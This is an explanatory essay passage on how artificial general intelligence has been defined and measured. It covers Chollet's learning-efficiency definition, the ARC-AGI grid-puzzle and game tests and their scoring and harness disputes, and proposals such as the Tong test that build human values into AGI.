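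One way to avoid the problem is to use no pretraining. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a tiny network by Liao and Gu that starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the test that Chollet published with his paper, and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single gaming graphics card. A large pretrained model may solve many more of the puzzles and still be a less efficient learner. CompressARC still has priors, because its designers built certain symmetries into the network.

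### ARC Prize's definition

Chollet's formula gives a score but doesn't say how high it must be for AGI. ARC Prize adds a threshold in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which requires an AGI to be able to learn "any skill a human can" and to do so "as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence.

Despite its emphasis on learning, this definition has much in common with human-level definitions. "Any skill a human can" requires the same breadth as humans, and taken literally it includes juggling and surgery. "As efficiently as a human can" sets people as the standard for efficiency. The main difference is that a system must be able to learn what people can learn, but doesn't have to know it already.

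We therefore still have to decide which people to compare AI systems with. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played unfamiliar computer games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. ARC Prize originally compared AI systems with the second-best human player on each level. It later switched to the median, partly because one lucky player could set a standard that skill alone would not reach.

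That median covers only the players who completed the level. Only 2 of 14 people finished one of the public games. ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by humans because at least two people beat each one, but that doesn't mean any one person could beat them all. The baseline is therefore the performance of a typical successful player, who is probably better at the harder levels than a typical member of the public.

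Autonomy is another open question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that Chollet's original definition doesn't settle whether performing tasks when prompted is enough. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this, because players receive no instructions and have to discover what counts as winning.

### Data, actions, computation and energy

A system can be efficient with one resource and wasteful with another. Chollet's formula counts information, but his paper also mentions time, energy, risk, the computation used to learn a skill, and the computation used to exercise it afterwards. For example, a pianist may need years to learn a piece but very little effort to play it.

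The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this almost a millionfold difference, though for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold.

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel thinks counting this information would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. With 100 billion for the person and 10 trillion for the model, the gap shrinks to a hundredfold. He replies that people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent without much of this information. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but they still learn a great deal through their other senses.

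Size might explain some of the gap. Larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a frontier model has adjustable parameters. Patel doubts that size explains much. In a standard formula for how a model's errors shrink during training, one term depends on the model's size and another on the amount of data. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the first term, so it would still need about a tenth as much data. However, the formula describes a particular way of training, and a better method might need less data.

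Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than humans and would have "read far less than us", while learning and reasoning much better. He objects to the amount of computing power that current models use for even simple queries. His standard is far stricter than ARC Prize's, and by definition the typical person could not meet it.

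**Actions.** ARC-AGI-3 combines data, time, computation and risk into one number, the count of moves a player needs to complete a level it has never seen. This penalises trying everything at random and allows direct comparison of people and machines. But only moves that affect the game count, so a model can reason for thousands of words between moves without penalty, which makes the number a very poor measure of computation.

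At least one model already outperforms people on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did this using a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

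**Computation and energy.** The same model looks far less efficient if we count what it costs to run. The test cost $17,332, which is more than $150 per game even if we divide it among all 110 non-public games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, mostly for their time. It estimates that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity.

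That last comparison exaggerates the difference, because the price of running Astra covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity. But that price would have to fall by a factor of more than 200,000 to match 0.067 cents. So Astra may already act "as efficiently as a human" in these games, but it is very unlikely to use energy as efficiently. ARC Prize's definition does not specify which kind of efficiency matters.

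### Slow mastery and fast forgetting

Suppose one system needs 100 hours to learn each of 50 skills and keeps them permanently, while another needs only five hours for each but forgets everything overnight. If they have the same priors and the skills are equally difficult for both, the fast learner is 20 times as efficient.

Chollet's formula would give the fast learner a higher score. It measures how efficiently a system reaches a fixed level of skill on each task separately, with nothing carried over between tasks. Remembering a skill, or continuing to improve beyond the required level, would not raise the slow learner's score. Yet most employers would prefer the slow learner, because once they have needed a skill on more than 20 different days, the fast learner has spent more time relearning it than the slow learner spent learning it once.

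An examiner could partly fix this by testing each skill a month later, when the fast learner would fail every test. ARC Prize's wording also helps, because a system that has to relearn surgery every morning hasn't really acquired the skill, and nobody can learn surgery in a day. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test memory only over short periods, because people should be able to finish each one in about 20 minutes.

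A different problem for ARC Prize is that, if AGI requires median human efficiency, a machine could eventually master everything people can do and still not qualify because it learned too slowly. About half of the people who complete a level also take more actions than the median, and few would doubt that they have general intelligence. A lower threshold, such as the efficiency of the slowest tenth of adults, would avoid this result but would be just as arbitrary.

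Current language models partly resemble both learners. They need huge amounts of training, and what they learn from it lasts. They can also pick up a task quickly from examples in the prompt, but this learning doesn't change the model, so it is lost unless the harness saves it.

### Evolution as a hidden cost

Comparing the training data of people and neural networks may be unfair because evolution has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network begins with random settings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and learning from a prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

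Prior knowledge affects how quickly people learn a new task. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game to hide the cues players normally rely on, such as which objects look like ladders or enemies. People usually finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the main cues were hidden.

Patel defends the efficiency view by arguing that the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model. He estimates its size at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a frontier model, though at two bits per letter it is less than 1 gigabyte. Chollet similarly describes evolution as a low-bandwidth process. He considers how much useful knowledge a newborn has, regardless of how many generations it took to evolve.

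A small genome could still contain a very good method of learning, and Patel suggests that evolution found roughly that. Chollet would not count this against people. He thinks a fair test must control for inherited knowledge, but he considers inherited ways of learning part of the intelligence he wants to measure.

Another reply is that people also quickly learn skills that evolution could not have prepared them for. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives mathematics, programming and driving as examples, according to Saanya Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*. He thinks this shows that people may simply have better learning machinery. Patel adds that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language, whereas developers use huge numbers of expert examples to teach pretrained models new skills. Amodei answers that developers collect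 such examples to help models generalise, not to cover every skill.

These replies make it unlikely that evolution explains the whole gap, but they don't show how much it does explain. They also suggest that a fair comparison should either start with a newborn and an untrained network and count everything that follows as experience, or start with an adult and a trained model and count what each already knows as priors. Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving car's entire training mixes the two, because it leaves out the teenager's previous 16 years. Patel says that people are still at least a thousand times more efficient at learning to drive when those years are included.

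### Results without efficient learning

Users may not care how a system acquired its skills, just as Chen and colleagues thought the length of a chess master's training was irrelevant. Amodei calls the difference in data a genuine puzzle but guesses that it "probably doesn't matter".

The economics of AI strengthen this objection. Patel notes that training a person would make no sense if they had to read every public computer program before becoming a competent programmer. But a company can train a model that way once and use it in billions of sessions. If training costs $1 billion and the model is used in a billion sessions, training adds $1 to the cost of each session.

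Chollet can accept all of this because his claim is about intelligence, and an encyclopaedia can be useful without being intelligent. But if systems that learn inefficiently come to do nearly everything people want from AGI, what he defines as AGI will matter less to employers and governments than its name suggests, though it will still be of scientific interest.

Learning efficiency matters more the more often work presents problems that nobody could have trained for. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues think current methods can reliably automate tasks when the model has enough relevant knowledge and a clear way to check its answers. They say human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. That seems too strong, since a person who knows no chemistry will reason badly about chemical reactions. But people can often start working on an unfamiliar problem before anyone has assembled thousands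 of examples of it. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, require this every day.

### Measuring priors in practice

Calculating a system's score requires information about its priors, the knowledge it starts with, which Chollet concedes are "impractical to fully quantify". His formula also depends on the length of the shortest program that solves each task. No general method can calculate this length, and Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem.

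Another problem is that the measured difficulty of a task depends on the programming language. In Gurevich's example, the whole solution takes 100 bits to describe and the part still to be found takes 1, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every description is a million bits longer, the difficulty of the same task becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, the maximum. Gurevich does not think this matters much to Chollet's approach, because he regards the formula as inspiration for the approach and not as its foundation.

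Chollet's practical solution is to choose tasks that need only core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire in early childhood. This knowledge includes the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, along with basic geometry and counting. If everyone taking the test has this knowledge and nothing else that would help, their priors are roughly equal and the examiner doesn't have to measure them.

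This works well for people, who have rarely practised anything similar, but less well for a model whose developers may have trained it on millions of similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. Researchers can still make narrower comparisons, such as giving two learning methods the same pretraining and counting how many examples each needs to learn a new task. The result would show which method learns more efficiently from that starting point, even if nobody could say exactly how much the model already knew.

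Limiting a test to core knowledge also narrows it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tying the definition to one class of abstract puzzle could mean measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The definition covers any skill that people can learn, including languages, trades and professions. Many of these take people months or years to learn, and a fair comparison would have to follow both the person and the machine for that long.

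## What the ARC-AGI tests measured

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test with his definition in 2019, and ARC Prize has since added two more. All three present unfamiliar problems that require only core knowledge. The first two use puzzles made of coloured grids, and the third uses small computer games.

### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The test taker must work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

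The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models then became far larger but still did badly, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were the first models to show real progress.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

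These scores don't show where a system's skill came from. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, using pattern-finders that its designers built in based on core knowledge. In Chollet's terms, those pattern-finders are priors, and the percentage of puzzles solved is not adjusted for them.

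Training on similar puzzles causes the same difficulty. The private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a developer could ask a model to invent more of them, solve them and check the answers automatically. The developer could then train the model on the reasoning that worked and repeat this millions of times. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of such training in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. When they gave it grids of bare numbers without mentioning the test, it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the test's colour code. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this had raised its score.

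### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win. In the game cd82, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to recreate a picture in the top left corner.

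Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

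ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, which should make training on the public set less useful.

### The efficiency score

For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the system used, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, squaring lowers the score of a system that needs 20 from 50% to 25%, and of one that needs 100 from 10% to 1%. ARC Prize wanted to give less credit for trying actions more or less blindly. In a 2025 trial with three hidden games, the winning entry explored widely, using a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%.

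In practice, the system that needs 100 actions would score nothing, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels but needs twice as many actions on the last scores 10/15 + (5/15 × 25%), or 75%. A system that never completes the last level can score at most 66.7%.

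Published descriptions of the baseline differ because the rules changed on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

| | At launch, March 2026 | Since 14 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Second-best of about ten first-time players | Median of the first-time players who completed the level |
| Maximum for one level | 100% | 115% |
| Maximum for the whole test | 100% | 100% |

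If an even number of people completed a level, the baseline is the slower of the two middle results. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give the maximum as 115%. Credit above 100% on one level can make up for a weak level in the same game, so a total of 100% no longer requires human efficiency on every level. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

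### Comparing models with people

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, about ten per game, and rejected or revised any that fewer than two people completed.

A typical person would score far below 100%. In ARC Prize's data on the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of 12 completed one of the hardest. People would presumably do worse on the private games, which are harder.

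The commenter momom2 called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", arguing that ARC Prize had designed the score to guarantee high human results and penalize anything lower. Chollet defended the formula on Hacker News as a fairly standard one adapted from robot navigation. He added that the testers were ordinary people, many unemployed or underemployed, whereas many AI tests use people with PhDs as the baseline.

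Critics are right that the headline compares the combined success of a group of people with one model's score on a much stricter scale. But people were still much better at these games in March, and the strict scale does not explain the models' low scores. Every completed level earns at least 4%, so a model that finished all of them would score at least 4% overall. A model that scored below 1% must have failed levels worth more than three quarters of the total.

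### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 | 0.00–0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
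| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The March scores come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the April rules, the same four models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why the two models failed. The models often identified what a key did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout. Completing a level could mislead them too. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push shapes into matching outlines, and it never recovered.

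Astra did much better at turning its observations into rules. It kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it also beat the human baseline for efficiency on almost every level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games.

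Many smaller models still fail at the games in ARC-AGI-3, and success on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 does not guarantee success on them. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the differences between models may come from the harness, which ARC Prize does not specify in its list of results.

### The harness dispute

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model's hidden reasoning disappears after every move, so it has to write down anything it wants to remember. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published results for six settings of how much the model reasons, including these four:

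| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra got better results and also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved with both harnesses, probably because it did not have to work things out again.

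A results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. On Hacker News, the commenter intenex quoted an OpenAI estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the harness used for Astra's 99.9%.

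If that estimate is right, the model mattered more than the harness. Replacing Sol with Astra adds about 55 points with the standard harness and 70 with the other. Changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. TNW's headline is therefore too strong, although the harness made a large difference.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next, and they would probably have done worse with only their notes. OpenAI also says that its harness changes two settings and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. That is reasonable to test, but the standard harness measures a model's note-taking as well as its ability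 to learn.

The designers of a harness made for a particular test may have done some of the thinking for the model. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

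Two games are weak evidence for that. The Decoder describes tr87 as a known game, but it was not one of the three that the researchers had worked with. The harness therefore helped with one new game, tr87, and failed to help with another, bp35. People also found bp35 harder, with only two of 14 players completing it, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could see the screen and play at least one game well when the Duke harness let it write code to search its earlier moves.

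Harnesses had already raised scores on the grid puzzles. One from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 later completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness from Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it.

ARC Prize initially kept harness results off its official leaderboard, though it expected companies to build the best general ideas into their products. Companies had already done this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Since Astra, ARC Prize has reported results from both the standard harness and the adapter.

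### Saturation and the charge of moving goalposts

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The simplicity of the games is one reason for this caution, and Chollet's criterion for AGI gives a more general one. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". No single test can establish this, because a system that passes one test may still fail the next. Failing a test that ordinary people pass is much stronger evidence than passing one, because it shows that the system still lacks something.

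Critics suspected that ARC Prize would always find another reason to withhold the AGI label. In March 2026, a poster in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that Chollet would accuse companies of gaming the test and then release ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize is indeed planning another test, but it accepted Astra's result as meaningful progress and did not attribute it to gaming.

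Well before Astra, ARC Prize also published the caveat that high scores on these tests do not show that a system is AGI. The caveat appears in *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a post about one of his talks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new tests as AI improves. ARC Prize therefore did not change its criterion to exclude Astra.

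The publicity for ARC-AGI was less careful, and the launch of the human data included the line "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* shows how some journalists understood the test. People who had heard that low scores proved AGI had not arrived could easily expect high scores to prove that it had.

A more serious weakness of Chollet's criterion is that it sets no point at which to stop looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Researchers can fail to find such a task, but they cannot prove that none exists. They also need to decide what "easy" means. ARC Prize accepted games that only two people completed, and with a bar that low, researchers may keep finding new tasks for a very long time. The criterion would be easier to apply if ARC Prize stated in advance what share of ordinary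 people must succeed at a task and how long the search must fail before it would declare that AGI had arrived.

### The next test

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. ARC Prize now wants to test something close to this, and said in September that it was exploring how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses the abilities it gains from improving itself to improve itself further. Case and Danger already describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation.

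A test of innovation may not fit Chollet's criterion, because many ordinary people can learn an unfamiliar game in 20 minutes but very few ever produce an important innovation. If ordinary people could not pass the test, an AI system's failure would not show that it lacked an ability they have, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be much stronger. ARC Prize could avoid this by testing smaller inventions that most people can manage, such as making up a game or improvising a tool from kitchen items.

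## Whether AGI must share human values and social beliefs

The ARC-AGI games measure how efficiently a player reaches a goal the designers chose, but not which goals it would choose for itself or whether it would harm someone to reach them. Most definitions of AGI don't address these questions, but a few researchers think a system's values are part of what makes it generally intelligent.

### Four different claims

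Someone who wants to put values into the definition could mean any of the following:

- An AGI must understand what people value and believe.
- An AGI must have values of its own.
- An AGI's values must agree with human ones.
- An AGI's conclusions must be consistent with what a society believes.

A person can meet some of these conditions but not others. A skilled con artist understands his victims' hopes but does not share them. A hermit who cares only about composing chess problems has values that few people share. A doctor may want her patients to be healthy, as they do, and still reject most of what they believe about diet.

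Understanding what people value is an ability, and tests of social cognition already cover part of it. Requiring a system to share those values or a society's beliefs is more controversial because it concerns the system's goals and conclusions. Agreement with a society's beliefs is a possible condition for AGI, but researchers rarely, if ever, define AGI that way. The closest statements are about how to build AI rather than which systems to call AGI.

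### The Tong test

The most detailed case for including values comes from Song-Chun Zhu, who taught AI in the United States for many years and now directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He and nine others wrote *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a test to replace the Turing test. "Tong" is how the Chinese character for "general" is pronounced.

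Peng and colleagues look for five characteristics in an AGI:

- It can handle an unlimited number of tasks, including ones that nobody defined in advance.
- It sets itself tasks without detailed instructions.
- Its values agree with human values.
- It understands physical and social causes.
- It has a body, real or virtual, and can act among people.

They define a task as a pair of sets of situations, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). The task can start in any situation in the initial set and is complete in any situation in the target set. To fill a cup, for example, the system has to get from any situation in which the cup is empty to one in which it is full, whatever the rest of the kitchen looks like. The same notation covers social tasks, because a situation includes what each person believes. A system might have to get from a situation in which a child thinks her toy is lost to one in which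 she knows where it is.

Their argument for requiring an unlimited number of tasks is weak. They ask why 101 tasks would make a system general if 100 do not, and conclude that no finite number is enough. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. The requirement is also trivial to meet, since a simple program can add endlessly many pairs of numbers. The variety of the tasks matters much more than whether their number is finite.

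The argument for values is more interesting, and runs roughly as follows:

1. In ordinary life, things happen that nobody has written a rule for. A household robot may come across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside some spilled coffee, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors.
2. A general system must therefore be able to decide for itself what needs doing.
3. It cannot decide this unless it prefers some outcomes to others, so it needs values.
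4. If its decisions are to satisfy human needs, those values must agree with human ones.

Peng and colleagues use "values" to mean something broader than the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. That reward is usually specific to one task, such as winning a game, while a value, such as preferring tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition, can apply to any task.

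The third step is plausible, although a system could also work out its tasks from one standing instruction, such as "look after this family". It is debatable whether the resulting preferences would be the system's own. The fourth step assumes that people develop AGI to serve human society, which Peng and colleagues state openly. Without that assumption, the argument supports only the claim that an AGI must have values of some kind, since a burglar in the same house would also notice the hundred-dollar bill and set himself a task.

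### Scoring values

The test takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world, which people can enter through virtual reality. The test generates a new scene each time so that a system can't memorise the answers. Examiners rate the system from level 1 to level 5 on five kinds of ability: vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning. The ability levels are based partly on milestones in infant development. A sixth rating covers values, on a separate five-level scale that runs from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Clearing a table, for instance, might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning.

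To measure a system's values, the examiners watch what it does without instructions. In one scene, a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the system moves the cup to a safer place, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that it values safety.

This is a sensible way to find out what a system does without instructions, but the result is hard to interpret. A system that leaves the cup alone may not care about broken cups, or it may not have seen the cup or realised that it could fall. Examiners could separate these explanations by asking the system afterwards whether the cup was in danger. Success is also ambiguous, because a developer could train a system to move cups away from edges without giving it a wider concern for safety. Examiners would therefore need to test many different hazards, including some that developers were unlikely to anticipate.

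Ranking values by level raises another problem. A soldier who risks his life for a brutal regime may be acting on his group's values, which belong to the top level, while a refugee who flees it is protecting her own survival. It would be odd to call the soldier's values better, and even odder to infer that he is more intelligent.

In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), Goertzel said the test looked "fairly reasonable" but measured "human-capable AGI", not AGI in general. He thinks standardised environments are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for precise instruments like thermometers. His criticism applies especially to the test's value levels. Peng and colleagues based these on theories of human needs, but an intelligent machine might not need food or friendship.

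Peng and colleagues reported no scores, but Zhu's group has since applied the test to TongTong, a simulated little girl. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk Zhu gave at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes TongTong as having "her own value system" and reports that its intelligence matched that of a three- or four-year-old child on the test. In an interview with the broadcaster CGTN, Zhu called TongTong "really the first AGI agent". He said it began in a small room with some toys on a desktop and later moved to an apartment with a simulated family, then to a kindergarten and a town.

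By contrast, Peng and colleagues judged that the large language models of 2023 were not AGI, because the models handled only language and did not set their own tasks based on values like those of human society. The point about language is out of date, since newer models also work with images and sound. Even so, this definition is far from the others. Hendrycks and colleagues would give a typical four-year-old a low score, but Zhu calls a system at that level AGI because of how it is organised and how it develops.

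Zhu presents this as an alternative to the American approach. According to CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a summary of an interview from January 2025, he wants China to explore several routes to general AI, including models of human cognition that need little data, instead of copying the American focus on large language models. In *AI gets a mind of its own*, a feature that his institute, BIGAI, sponsored, he also said that Chinese thought about the mind is crucial for guiding AGI towards behaviour that benefits people.

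### Values as a motive for learning

Zhu's group later developed the idea into a general theory. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by its cognitive architecture (C), skills (U) and values (V), and calls an agent that reaches the human level in all three a "Tong Agent".

A hungry agent in a kitchen would proceed like this:

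1. It selects the value to pursue now, in this case food. The choice depends on its personal profile, so a very diligent agent might finish its work first.
2. It selects skills that could help, such as recognising ingredients and reading a recipe.
3. It uses those skills to build a graph of the scene, which records facts such as "the pot is on the stove".
4. It imagines future graphs in which it would be better off, such as one with a cooked meal on the table.
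5. It looks for a path from the present graph to one of the future ones. That path is its task.

As the agent satisfies its basic needs, it acquires new values and then learns the skills to pursue them. He and colleagues distinguish three stages. The agent first cares about its own health, safety and comfort. It then begins to care about its relations with others, including reputation, etiquette and responsibility, and finally about collective goods such as democracy and the rule of law.

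The mathematics mostly concerns whether this development stops. In the simplest example, the agent's whole state x changes according to dx/dt = Ax, where A is a fixed symmetric matrix. If all of A's eigenvalues (the rates at which the state's independent components grow or shrink) are negative, the state settles at zero. Taken literally, this would leave the agent with no skills or values. The equations would need a different resting point to describe a mature agent, and even then they would not specify which values count as human-level.

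The theory's best argument is that limited values can limit intelligence. Monkeys are physically able to make fire by rubbing sticks together, but they never do, and He and colleagues think this is because they don't see the value of it. After a monkey has learned to feed itself and reproduce, it has little reason to learn more. On this account, a definition of AGI that ignores values leaves out one of the main causes of learning.

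This is probably true to some extent, since people also learn more about subjects they care about. However, He and colleagues say monkeys don't understand that rubbing sticks could produce fire, which is a gap in knowledge as well as in values. An agent also doesn't need human values to keep learning. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have reason to learn about fire, metals, electricity and human psychology. The argument therefore supports giving an AGI an open-ended goal, but it could be one that no person shares.

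### Social norms and national law

He and colleagues also come fairly close to claiming that an AGI must agree with its society. They complain that chatbots learn from many people with conflicting values, and so may give answers that "deviate from mainstream societal norms". They propose that developers define clear values in advance. They report no measurements of how often chatbots deviate, or from whose norms. Their complaint is more about values than factual beliefs, so it does not require an AGI to accept whatever its society thinks is true.

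Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, made a more explicit proposal in a July 2026 internal letter, which OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* describes in detail. He wants to write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's value function as basic axioms, instead of adding safety measures to finished models. The AI would work for human welfare and be loyal to the laws of the state.

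Tang defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. The norms and laws are part of his plan for making such a system safe, not part of this definition. The letter is therefore not evidence that Chinese researchers define AGI by loyalty to the state.

An OhmyNews article suggests that axioms deep inside a model would be harder to remove than an external filter. That remains to be shown, because anyone can download the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model and train it further. The article also notes that governments elsewhere try to influence models' values. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of "ideological bias", so companies that want government contracts have to consider what the government counts as bias.

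### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig, also wants to connect AI with human values, but without changing the definition of intelligence. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his summary of it: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." The danger is that people specify the wrong objective. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

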